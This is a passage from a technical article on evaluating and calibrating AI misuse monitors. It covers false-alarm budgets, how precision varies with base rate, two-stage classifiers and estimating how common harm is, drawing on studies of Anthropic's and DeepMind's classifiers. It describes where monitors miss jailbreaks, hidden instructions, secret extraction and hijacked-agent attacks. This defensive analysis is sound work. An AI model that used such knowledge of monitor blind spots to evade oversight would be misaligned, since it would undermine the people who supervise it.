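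The hijacked-agent test had the most extreme result. The agent attempted each case ten times, and Gao counted a false alarm if any harmless attempt scored above the threshold. One monitor, which averaged the model's internal values over the whole request, had an AUC of 0.922 for individual attempts. Of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack at least once, it caught none at the 5% budget and four at the 10% budget.

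The change from attempts to cases explains some of this contrast. The threshold must be above the highest of up to ten harmless scores to avoid a false alarm on a case, which is stricter than ranking one attempt correctly against another. When Gao reset the thresholds using only the first attempt at each case, the text-only monitor's TPR at the 5% budget rose from 5% to 36%. An operator who counts false alarms per task would face the stricter requirement unless the agent never retries a task.

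At the 10% budget, the main monitors for hijacked agents had FPRs of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data, although their thresholds had been certified for 10% on the calibration data. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, so the test cases probably differed from the calibration cases. At the 5% budget, the text-only monitor had two false alarms, both on tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, where its FPR was 14%, compared with 2.7% overall.

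Gao also found that a monitor's TPR at a fixed budget can rise even as its AUC falls. Gao trained an experimental version of the refusal monitor to maximize partial AUC for FPRs from 0 to 10% instead of the full AUC. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer choosing by AUC would have rejected the version that performed better at that budget. The experiment does not show that this training method is reliable, because Gao had already seen the test results when trying it, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget reduced the TPR from 72% to 57%.

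The study has other limits. The monitored models have only 3 to 7 billion parameters in the refusal and agent settings. Gao had seen earlier results on the high-stakes and refusal data, and 207 of the 969 refusal test requests also appeared in the training data. Leaving those requests out made little difference, with TPRs of 71% and 77% at the two budgets. The hijacked-agent test covered one kind of attack and had fewer than the planned minimum of 40 positive cases. Its results were also unstable: when Gao used a single attempt per case, the text-only monitor's TPR at the 10% budget ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on the attempt. The four settings are not a random sample of monitors, so the study can't estimate how often such failures happen.

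### Monitors compared at the same FPR

A language model's own refusals can serve as a benchmark for a monitor. Counting each refusal as a flag gives the model one operating point, with a TPR and an FPR but no adjustable threshold. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) used this benchmark for 15 openly available models. The test set had 1,712 harmful prompts and 536 harmless ones, reworded so that many of the harmful prompts looked innocent and the harmless ones looked suspicious. The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

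For each model, Mishra and colleagues then set every monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. The table shows the medians for several monitors. Latent Guard compares the model's internal values with their averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 is a separate safety classifier. The linear and neural-network probes use the model's internal values at the end of the user's instruction.

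| Monitor | AUC | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.779 | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 40% |
| Neural-network probe | 0.809 | 36% |
| Linear probe | 0.809 | 32% |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the instruction | 0.62 | 23% |
| The model's own refusals | None | 32% |

The monitor that caught the most harm had a lower AUC than three of the others. On prompts similar to the training data, all the monitors based on internal values had AUCs of at least 0.998, so an ordinary test would not have revealed these differences.

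The best monitor's advantage over refusals is smaller than it appears in the table. The medians differ by 12 percentage points, but the median improvement within a model was 7.4 points. The monitor was clearly better than the refusals in 12 of the 15 models and clearly worse in none.

Even this improvement may add little protection, because the monitor mostly detects the model's decision to refuse. Just before a reply, the model's internal activations reflect what it is about to do. When two models disagreed about whether to refuse a prompt, each model's scores tended to follow its own decision. The monitor flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the median model refused, but only 18% of those it answered. The model answered about 68% of the harmful prompts, so compared with flagging exactly the prompts the model refused, the monitor gains about 12 points of TPR on the answered prompts and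 loses about 2 on the refused ones.

Many of those "answers" were not harmful. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In a check of 135 unmatched replies to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals worded differently. Much of the monitor's gain therefore came from recognizing refusals that the labeling rule missed.

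A monitor's TPR can overstate how much harm it prevents. If it flags only requests that the model would have refused anyway, blocking them prevents no additional harm. Latent Guard at the end of the instruction depended much less on the model's decision, but it caught less harm than the refusals did. If a monitor is meant to stop harmful replies, its TPR on prompts that the model answers harmfully is more informative.

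The best monitor at a given FPR can also depend on the kind of harm. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on 18 datasets containing 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts. Fomin tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training, and compared the results with PromptGuard 2 at its FPR of 0.4% and Llama Guard 3 at its FPR of 3.0%. The table gives the TPRs.

| Kind of prompt | Probe, 0.4% FPR | PromptGuard 2, 0.4% FPR | Probe, 3.0% FPR | Llama Guard 3, 3.0% FPR |
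|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly harmful requests | 45.8% | 36.7% | 63.9% | 97.4% |
| Jailbreaks | 20.4% | 48.5% | 55.6% | 28.9% |
| Instructions hidden in outside data | 20.5% | 37.3% | 60.4% | 27.4% |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 11.5% | 100% | 54.1% | 15.2% |
| Attacks through an agent's tools | 24.3% | Not tested | 87.9% | Not tested |

The probe caught 88% of attacks through an agent's tools at an FPR of 3.0%, but only 24% at an FPR of 0.4%. Llama Guard 3 would catch nearly all the harm if every harmful user made direct requests, but only about 15% if they all tried to extract secrets. So even at a fixed FPR, an operator can't know the TPR without knowing how common each kind of harm is. A representative sample of real misuse would show this, but operators rarely have one.

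### Thresholds on new data

A threshold that works well on one dataset may work badly on another. Fomin found that the threshold with the highest F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. For all the datasets together, the best threshold was 0.01, which gave an F1 of 0.848, compared with 0.793 at the default of 0.5.

Some of this variation comes from F1 itself, which favors a lower threshold when more of the items are malicious. In one dataset with a best threshold of 0.01, 95% of the prompts were malicious. But another dataset had the same best threshold with only 37% malicious prompts, and the dataset with the best threshold of 0.73 was about half malicious. If only the malicious share mattered, the half-malicious dataset would have had a lower best threshold than the 37% one, so the scores themselves must have differed between the datasets.

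The FPRs on entirely harmless datasets show the same problem without depending on a base rate. Fomin's probes had these FPRs at a threshold of 0.5, on collections left out of their training:

| Harmless collection | FPR |
|---|---|
| Dolly, a set of instructions | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca, another set of instructions | 2.0% |
| SoftAge, a set of prompts | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts, a varied set of prompts | 7.6% |
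| Enron, a company's emails | 17.4% |

The highest false positive rate is more than 40 times the lowest. If users began pasting in more emails, such a monitor would raise more false alarms even if misuse stayed the same.

Standard tests often miss how much a probe's performance drops on new data, because their training and test data come from the same sources. When Fomin split each dataset between training and testing, the probe's AUC was 0.996. When the test dataset was entirely new, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across the four main models tested, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could score well by detecting which dataset a prompt came from.

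Mishra and colleagues found that a threshold set on one kind of harmless prompt can fail on another. They chose a linear probe's threshold using harmless prompts with alarming words, so that the probe flagged as many of them as the model refused. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, while the model refused only 4% of them.

Input length can have a similar effect. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds using short prompts and then tested their probes on harmless prompts that were mostly over 900,000 tokens long. (A token is a word or part of a word.) One design had an FPR of 1.1% on short prompts and 82% on long ones. It used the highest score anywhere in the input, and a longer input has more chances to contain a high score. Other designs avoided the problem, including the one they selected for further tests, which had an FPR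 of 0.7% on short prompts and 1.2% on long ones.

Language models prompted to act as classifiers have no threshold to carry over, but the wording of the prompt has a similar role. Fomin tested four prompts on one such model for detecting instructions hidden in outside data. The prompt with the fewest false alarms had a TPR of 23.5% at an FPR of 0.5%. Another, which told the model to act as a security analyst, had a TPR of 93% at an FPR of 18.9%. Kramár and colleagues tried nine prompts for detecting cyberattacks and found that different prompts mainly traded misses for false alarms. None reduced both compared with the original. An operator can therefore move the operating point by changing the prompt, but less precisely than by moving a threshold.

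### How Anthropic sets thresholds

Anthropic has published both its method for choosing thresholds for its classifiers for information about weapons and the results on real traffic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier for users' inputs and another for the model's outputs, using examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and prohibited topics.

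An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. Sharma and colleagues then retrained the classifiers for chemical weapons and tried many pairs of input and output thresholds. They kept the pair with the highest TPR on a set of jailbreak attempts, subject to three limits on false alarms:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more refusals than without the classifiers on multi-turn conversations from WildChat;
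- an FPR of at most 5% on single-turn WildChat prompts;
- at most 5 percentage points more refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

This is the rule for a false-alarm budget, with a separate budget for each kind of harmless traffic. The researchers also needed harmful examples because they had two thresholds to combine.

The resulting system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that used methods left out of its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The true increase could be roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points from sampling error alone.

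Sharma and colleagues' best-known robustness result came from a prototype with a different operating point, which refused 44% of traffic. Over more than 3,000 estimated hours of testing, outside participants found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets detailed answers to most prohibited questions. The classifiers with the 0.38-point increase had only automated tests, so the prototype's robustness result and these classifiers' false-alarm rate do not describe the same monitor.

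The average increase in refusals also hides large differences between users:

| Harmless traffic | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Questions from MMLU-Chemistry, a general test | 1.50% |
| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Questions from GPQA-Chemistry, a harder test | 26.05% |

The Claude.ai and WildChat figures count only refusals that the classifiers added. If 1% of harmless traffic resembled the GPQA questions, that traffic alone would add 0.26 percentage points to the overall FPR. The service with 10 million exchanges a day would then wrongly refuse about 26,000 more of them daily, nearly all from people with advanced questions about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally had lower FPRs on such questions at the same robustness.

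For the next generation, *Constitutional Classifiers++* usually set a classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Anthropic then measured several systems on production traffic and paid outside testers to attack them. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions.

| System | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
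|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt version of the older system | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The final system's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores real traffic without acting on it. Anthropic compares this with 0.38% for the first classifiers, a drop of almost nine-tenths, but the two systems covered different topics and protected different models. The rebuilt older system is a fairer comparison because it covered the same topics as the new ones. It had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so refusals fell by about a third.

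The classifiers with thresholds set at 0.1% on WildChat had a refusal rate below 0.1% in production. But a threshold set on public conversations can also produce more flags than intended. In the study that moved thresholds from WildChat to another chatbot collection, flags on harmless messages at least doubled. Shadow deployment is a better check because it measures the flag rate on the traffic the monitor will handle.

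No equivalent check exists for the TPR. The number of vulnerabilities per attempt is a sensible substitute, since it measures resistance to people trying hard to evade the monitor, but the counts are small. At the rebuilt system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average. Even at that rate, there would be one or none about 12% of the time, so the final system's result is encouraging but not conclusive. The result also doesn't measure what share of real users' harmful requests the system would catch.

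### How Google DeepMind sets thresholds

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimized a weighted sum of error rates, rather than fixing an FPR in advance. They calculated this sum on validation data kept separate from the training and test data. The weights were 50 for the FPR on ordinary prompts, 5 for the rate of missed attacks, and 2 for the FPR on harmless but suspicious-looking cybersecurity questions. They gave ordinary prompts the highest weight because attacks are rare and a monitor should almost never block ordinary use.

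The validation data contained only ordinary prompts and attacks, both short. The threshold therefore minimizes

5 × (1 − TPR) + 50 × FPR

On a smooth ROC curve, this sum is lowest where the slope is 10. The point with that slope minimizes expected cost at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 if a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, or at 1 in 1,000 if a miss is about 100 times as bad. The weights thus combine an assumption about the base rate with one about costs, and an operator can't determine either from the weights alone. If attacks became ten times as common and the costs stayed the same, the weight on misses would have to be ten times higher.

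Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1, which corresponds to a slope of 50. They changed the weight because the monitors missed too many attacks. The table shows how this change affected the selected probe design.

| Error on the test data | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short ordinary prompts | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on long ordinary prompts | 0.4% | 1.2% |
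| Missed short attacks | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks that a language model had disguised | 70% | 42% |

With 10 million ordinary prompts a day, the change would add about 50,000 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many attacks there are. If 1,000 short attacks arrive each day, the higher weight catches about 81 more of them, or one for roughly every 600 added false alarms.

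The weights also affect which monitor looks best. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted classifier, had the lowest total error of all the monitors when misses had a weight of 5. With a weight of 1, at least seven monitors did better, even though its decisions were the same. Unlike AUC, weighted error can show which monitor suits a particular operator, but only if the weights match that operator's base rate and the harm each kind of error would cause.

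### Two-stage monitors

A two-stage monitor can use a different threshold rule for each stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a sequence of two classifiers. The first had a threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from Anthropic's own attack tests, while the 0.1% limit on WildChat determined the second's threshold. The first classifier passed about 10% of traffic to the second, and in the final system the probe passed about 5.5%.

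The first stage raises the base rate for the second, because it removes much more harmless traffic than harmful traffic. With TPR₁ for the first stage's TPR,

base rate in the second stage = π × TPR₁ / share of traffic passed on

Suppose the first stage passes 10% of traffic and keeps 95% of the harm. The 95% is an assumption, as Anthropic has published no such figure for real misuse. The base rate then rises by a factor of 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5. In the service with 10 million exchanges a day, the results are:

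| | All traffic | Passed to the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful exchanges | 1,000 | 950 |
| Base rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,053 |

If the first stage passed 5.5% of traffic and kept 95% of the harmful traffic, the base rate in the traffic it passed would be 17 times the original. At that pass rate, the base rate could rise by a factor of at most 18, even if the first stage kept all the harmful traffic.

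The higher base rate also lowers the best likelihood-ratio threshold for the second stage, from about 10 to about 1 if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. But the operator has to measure the likelihood ratio on exchanges the first stage flagged, because these look more suspicious than ordinary traffic.

A higher base rate in the second stage doesn't guarantee that more of the final flags will be correct. Suppose the second classifier catches 90% of the harm it receives and would flag 0.1% of harmless exchanges if it checked all traffic. On its own, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and have a precision of 8.3%. The effect of adding the first stage depends on which harmless exchanges pass through:

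| Relation between the two stages' false alarms | Harm caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second stage works alone | 900 | 10,000 | 8.3% |
| The first stage passes every exchange that the second would wrongly flag | 855 | 10,000 | 7.9% |
| The false alarms are independent | 855 | 1,000 | 46% |

When the first stage passes every exchange that the second would wrongly flag, it reduces computation but prevents no false alarms. The second stage's FPR is ten times as high on the traffic it receives, which cancels out the benefit of the higher base rate. In either case, the first stage fails to pass on 50 harmful exchanges a day, and no second-stage threshold can recover them.

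Real systems probably fall between these extremes. As the first section noted, Anthropic's probe and external classifier each catch things the other misses, and the final system averages their scores with nearly equal weights. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe that referred fewer than 10% of prompts to a language model could have a lower total error than the language model alone. But the margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the reduction in cost is more certain than the improvement in accuracy.

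### Precision at assumed base rates

Given a monitor's published TPR and FPR, Bayes' rule gives its precision at any assumed base rate. The next table lists these precisions for several of the monitors above.

| Monitor and test data | TPR | FPR | Precision at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, jailbreaks and Claude.ai traffic | 95% | 0.38% | 20% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
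| Google DeepMind's selected probe, short prompts | 91.4% | 0.7% | 12% | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| Llama Guard 3, directly harmful requests | 97.4% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 0.32% | 0.03% |
| Fomin's probe, hidden instructions | 20.5% | 0.4% | 4.9% | 0.51% | 0.05% |

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, no monitor in the table would have a precision above 3%. Precision in deployment may differ, because the harmful examples came from test sets and the FPRs would change with the traffic. But these estimates help an operator decide what a flag can be used for. If a monitor blocks the responses it flags, a precision of 2.4% means about 40 wrong refusals for every correct one.

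A monitor's precision can vary widely between groups of users. On questions like those in GPQA-Chemistry, Anthropic's 2025 classifiers had an FPR of 26%. If 1 in 10,000 people asking such questions had harmful intentions, and the classifiers caught 95% of them, about 0.04% of the flags in that group would be correct.

A calculated precision also needs a margin of error, especially when the FPR is low. For the combined monitor of high-stakes inputs, Gao's rates correspond to 2 false alarms among 302 negative test inputs, which gives a 95% interval for the FPR of about 0.08% to 2.4%. Even if the TPR were exactly 64% and the base rate exactly 1 in 10,000, the monitor's precision could be anywhere from 0.3% to 7.4%. Researchers could make these results more useful by reporting the number of negative test inputs and the precision at several base rates, each with an interval.

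For Anthropic's final system, the TPR is missing. In shadow deployment, the system refused 0.05% of all queries, which would be 5,000 refusals a day in the service with 10 million exchanges a day. If 1,000 of those exchanges were harmful and the system caught 90% of them, 18% of the refusals would be correct. If it caught half, 10% would be. The first section's figure of 15% treated the 0.05% as an FPR. For a given TPR, the number of refusals also limits how common harm can be, so it provides some evidence about the base rate.

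## Estimating a base rate that is unknown and changes

An operator can count a monitor's flags, but the count combines harm that the monitor caught with false alarms. The flag rate is

flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for the base rate, π, gives

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator removes the flags that harmless exchanges alone would cause, and the denominator corrects for harm the monitor misses.

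### Why the FPR decides the answer

Suppose a monitor flags 5,000 of 10 million exchanges a day, or 0.05% of traffic. Its TPR is 90%, and its FPR, estimated from tests, is between 0.03% and 0.05%.

| FPR | Estimated base rate | Harmful exchanges a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 1 in 4,500 | 2,220 |
| 0.04% | 1 in 9,000 | 1,110 |
| 0.045% | 1 in 18,000 | 560 |
| 0.049% | 1 in 90,000 | 110 |
| 0.05% | 0 | 0 |

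Raising the FPR used in the formula by just 2 false alarms per 10,000 harmless exchanges lowers the estimate from more than 2,000 harmful exchanges a day to none. At an FPR of 0.06%, the estimate would be negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula gives this meaningless result whenever the flag rate is below the FPR.

An error in the TPR affects the estimate less. With the FPR at 0.04%, halving the TPR from 90% to 45% doubles the estimate, but no error in the TPR can reduce it to zero. Since the FPR is at least zero, the base rate can be at most the flag rate divided by the TPR, which is 1 in 1,800 when the TPR is 90%.

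Measuring the FPR well enough takes a lot of data. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), a paper on antibody surveys, splits the estimator's variance into three parts, from the samples used to measure the TPR, the FPR and the flag rate. A large AI service measures its flag rate on millions of exchanges, so that part is small. When harm is rare, the FPR sample usually contributes the most variance. If a monitor raises 12 false alarms on 30,000 harmless exchanges, its estimated FPR is 0.04%, with a 95% interval of 0.02% to 0.07%. With a flag rate of 0.05%, the base rate could then be anything from zero to about 1 in 3,100.

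To estimate a base rate of 1 in 9,000 to within 20%, the operator would need about 3.8 million exchanges known to be harmless, and someone would have to check them. But checking only about 860,000 random exchanges would give the base rate directly, with the same margin of error.

A 2020 antibody survey in Santa Clara, California, had this problem. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020) reports that the researchers first measured their test's FPR on 371 samples without antibodies, and 3 tested positive, giving an FPR of 0.8% with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.3%. Nearly every method of calculating a confidence interval for the share of people with antibodies gave one that included zero. The team then collected results from 2,953 more samples to measure the FPR more precisely.

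When the condition is common, the correction changes the estimate little. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-on instructions and code for AI agents, and flagged 26.1% of them. With a TPR of 82.5% and an FPR of 5.8%, the corrected share was 26.5%. The FPR was measured on only 137 safe skills, so it could plausibly be from 3% to 11%, but across that range the corrected share only falls from about 29% to 21%.

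An operator can use simulation to carry these uncertainties through to the final estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a language model that judges whether two reviewers' comments on a scientific paper are similar. It redraws the papers, the TPR and the FPR 10,000 times, with a spread that reflects the size of each sample, and applies the formula each time. The judge's FPR was 3.2%, measured on 94 pairs. An FPR that high is tolerable if similar pairs are common, but it would make the judge useless for estimating a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

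### Reviewing only the flags

Reviewers can remove the uncertainty about false alarms by checking the flags. The flag rate times the precision is the share of traffic that is both harmful and flagged, which equals π × TPR. The base rate is therefore

π = flag rate × precision / TPR

This version doesn't need the FPR, but it still needs the TPR. Suppose reviewers check all 5,000 flags and find that 900 are correct:

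| TPR | Harmful exchanges a day | Missed | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1,800 | 900 | 1 in 5,600 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 8,100 | 1 in 1,100 |

The reviewers see the same 5,000 exchanges in every row. Checking them again, or more carefully, cannot show which row is right, because the missed exchanges are all among those nobody reviewed. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, makes the same argument about content moderation. Platforms review mostly high-risk items, so the share of violations among reviewed items is a poor estimate of the share on the platform. Tests on known harmful examples can measure the TPR, but only for the kinds of harm in the test.

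Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an extreme case in *Catching One in Five*, in which an automated pass/fail check flagged none of 100 test conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. People who read all 100 confirmed 23 distinct defects. With a TPR and an FPR of zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes zero divided by zero, so no correction can recover the true rate.

A fault in the system's design caused this. A language model also graded the conversations, and it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220. But the automated check ignored these notes and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. An operator who reviewed only flagged conversations would have had none to review.

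### Random audits

The most direct way to estimate the base rate is to check a random sample of all traffic, flagged or not. This doesn't require knowing the TPR or FPR, or assuming anything about how harmful exchanges score. Its weakness is that it finds few harmful exchanges. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 exchanges contains one harmful exchange on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none.

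If reviewers check n exchanges and find none harmful, the 95% upper bound on the base rate is about 3 / n, by the same calculation that gave the minimum sample for a false-alarm budget. For 10,000 exchanges, the bound is about 3 in 10,000, so a service with 10 million exchanges a day could still have up to 3,000 harmful ones a day. If reviewers find one harmful exchange in the 10,000, the 95% interval is still wide, from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Reviewers would need to check about 960,000 exchanges to estimate a base rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 20%.

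Language models can label samples of that size, but when the base rate is low, their false positives can make the estimate far too high. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year at Pinterest. The system uses a language model to label sampled content and estimates what share of views went to content that violates a given policy. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labeler has an FPR of 0.1%, about half of the violations it reports are false. At a base rate of 0.01%, a labeler with that FPR and a TPR of 90% would report about 11 times the true rate.

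Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labeler's FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For a base rate of 1 in 10,000, leaving the figure uncorrected would require an FPR below 1 in 100,000, and confirming that takes a test on about 300,000 harmless items. It is easier to have people recheck everything the labeler calls harmful. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges, a labeler with an FPR of 0.1% produces only about ten false positives. Rechecking doesn't recover the harm that the labeler missed, but missing 10% of the harm lowers the estimate by only 10%.

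### Auditing more high-scoring exchanges

An audit finds more harm if it samples high-scoring exchanges more often. The operator then has to weight each result by the number of exchanges it stands for, which is one divided by the exchange's chance of selection. Leipus combines this weighting with a correction for reviewers' mistakes:

π = (1 / N) × Σ (1 / pᵢ) × (yᵢ − FPR_r) / (TPR_r − FPR_r)

The sum is over the audited exchanges. N is the total number of exchanges, pᵢ is the chance that the audit selected exchange i, and yᵢ is 1 if the reviewer called it harmful and 0 otherwise. TPR_r and FPR_r are the reviewers' true and false positive rates. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the last fraction equals yᵢ.

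The next table divides 10,000 reviews among three score bands. It uses the example monitor from the section on threshold rules, with 1,000 harmful exchanges among 10 million. The division is close to the one that minimizes the estimate's variance.

| Score band | Exchanges | Harmful | Reviewed | Harmful found, on average | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold for an FPR of 0.1% | 10,700 | 700 | 700 | 46 | 15 |
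| Between the thresholds for 0.1% and 1% | 90,200 | 200 | 1,100 | 2.4 | 82 |
| Below the threshold for 1% | 9,899,100 | 100 | 8,200 | 0.08 | 1,207 |

The audit finds about 48 harmful exchanges instead of one. Its standard error is about 380 harmful exchanges a day, compared with 1,000 for a random audit of the same size. A random audit would need about 68,000 reviews to reach the same standard error.

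The gain is large for harm that the monitor ranks highly, but small for harm that it misses. Reviewers have a 92% chance of finding no harm in the lowest band. The estimate is then about 900 harmful exchanges, and the 95% upper bound for that band alone is about 3,600. Most reviews still have to go to low-scoring exchanges, because almost all the remaining uncertainty is there. If reviewers wrongly label one exchange in the lowest band as harmful, the estimate rises by 1,207, more than doubling. At Pinterest, experts recheck the labels that most affect the result before anyone accepts an unusual rise as real.

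Pinterest's version uses a continuous weight instead of bands. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views times its risk score, with a small constant added to the score so that every item can be selected. Compared with sampling by views alone, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas.

In a simulation where 0.5% of items were violations, using risk scores to set each item's chance of being audited made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Sampling by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling by the score itself, because a few low-scoring violations then had enormous weights in the estimate. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated risk score much worse at separating violations from other content, the interval became 63% wider, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average.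 A score-weighted audit therefore doesn't require a stable TPR or FPR, as long as the operator knows each item's chance of selection.

However, audits are slow to detect change. Dobi and colleagues give a planning formula for the smallest change that comparing one week with another would usually detect. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 random reviews a day, that is a rise of about 150%. For the audit in the table, it is about 57%. These values are rough because the formula relies on a normal approximation that works poorly for small counts. Using more days would detect smaller changes, but the older exchanges may no longer represent current traffic.

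### Two estimators for label shift

Label-shift estimators may estimate the base rate faster because they need no labels from current traffic. They start with labeled examples of both groups, unlike the unsupervised methods for estimating a contamination ratio. They assume label shift, meaning that only the base rate has changed.

Suppose a monitor has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, and was developed on equal numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges. It assigns a 0.9 probability of harm to the exchanges it flags and 0.1 to the rest. It flags 18% of exchanges in new traffic.

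Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. In the example, it leads to two equations:

flagged: 0.9 × π + 0.1 × (1 − π) = 0.18

not flagged: 0.1 × π + 0.9 × (1 − π) = 0.82

Both give π = 10%. With two classes, the method is the same as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. With more classes, it solves one equation per class, so an operator could estimate the base rates of several kinds of harm at once. Besides label shift, the method requires examples of every class in the original data and an invertible confusion matrix. For two classes, the matrix is invertible if the TPR and FPR differ. The classifier's probabilities don't have to be accurate. The method can produce negative estimates for rare classes, which Lipton and colleagues replace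 with zero.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the probabilities themselves. Their procedure repeats two steps:

1. Correct every exchange's probability of harm for the current estimate of the base rate, using the odds formula from the section on threshold rules. The first estimate is the base rate in the training data.
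2. Average the corrected probabilities over the new traffic. The average is the next estimate of the base rate.

In the example, the estimates develop as follows:

| Round | Base rate assumed | Probability if flagged | Probability if not flagged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 10% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 74.4% | 3.5% | 16.2% |
| 3 | 16.2% | 63.6% | 2.1% | 13.2% |
| Final | 10% | 50% | 1.2% | 10% |

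The procedure stops when the average equals the assumed base rate. It is an instance of the EM algorithm, a standard method for fitting models when some information is missing, in this case the labels. Each round makes the observed data more probable under the estimated base rate.

This method needs well-calibrated probabilities, as Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, show with a two-class example. In a symmetric case like the one above, their result implies an error in the base rate of

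(1 − 2π) × (c − TPR) / (2c − 1)

where c is the probability that the classifier returns for flagged items. If the monitor were overconfident and returned 0.95 and 0.05, the final estimate would be 14.4% instead of 10%. The confusion-matrix method would still give 10%. But when a classifier returns a range of scores and has good calibration, the iterative method is more precise, because it uses the whole range. In experiments by Garg and colleagues, its mean squared error was as little as a tenth of the other method's.

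Both methods can be noticeably wrong even when label shift holds. Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on equal numbers of two artificial classes and applied it to test sets with different shares of the first class. These are averages over ten runs:

| True share | Iterative method | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
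| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

The estimates lean toward the training share of 50%. The confusion matrix's errors are probably larger partly because Saerens and colleagues measured the matrix on the network's own training data, where a network usually looks more accurate than it is. An error of 4.7 percentage points, as in the first row, is 470 times a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

Detecting a change in the base rate is easier than measuring it. In the same experiment, a statistical test of whether the class shares had changed gave the right answer in all ten runs at each of the nine shares tested. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the base rate has changed if and only if the distribution of the classifier's outputs has changed. An operator could test for this every day without labels. But if the label shift assumption doesn't hold, the distribution may change for reasons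 unrelated to the base rate.

### When wording and users change

Label shift is a natural assumption for a disease, which tends to cause the same symptoms whether it is rare or common. Misuse is less stable, because people can reword requests that a monitor blocks, and a successful jailbreak can spread quickly among users. Harmless traffic also changes when a company releases a new product or a new group of customers arrives. In each case, the TPR or FPR changes along with the mix of exchanges.

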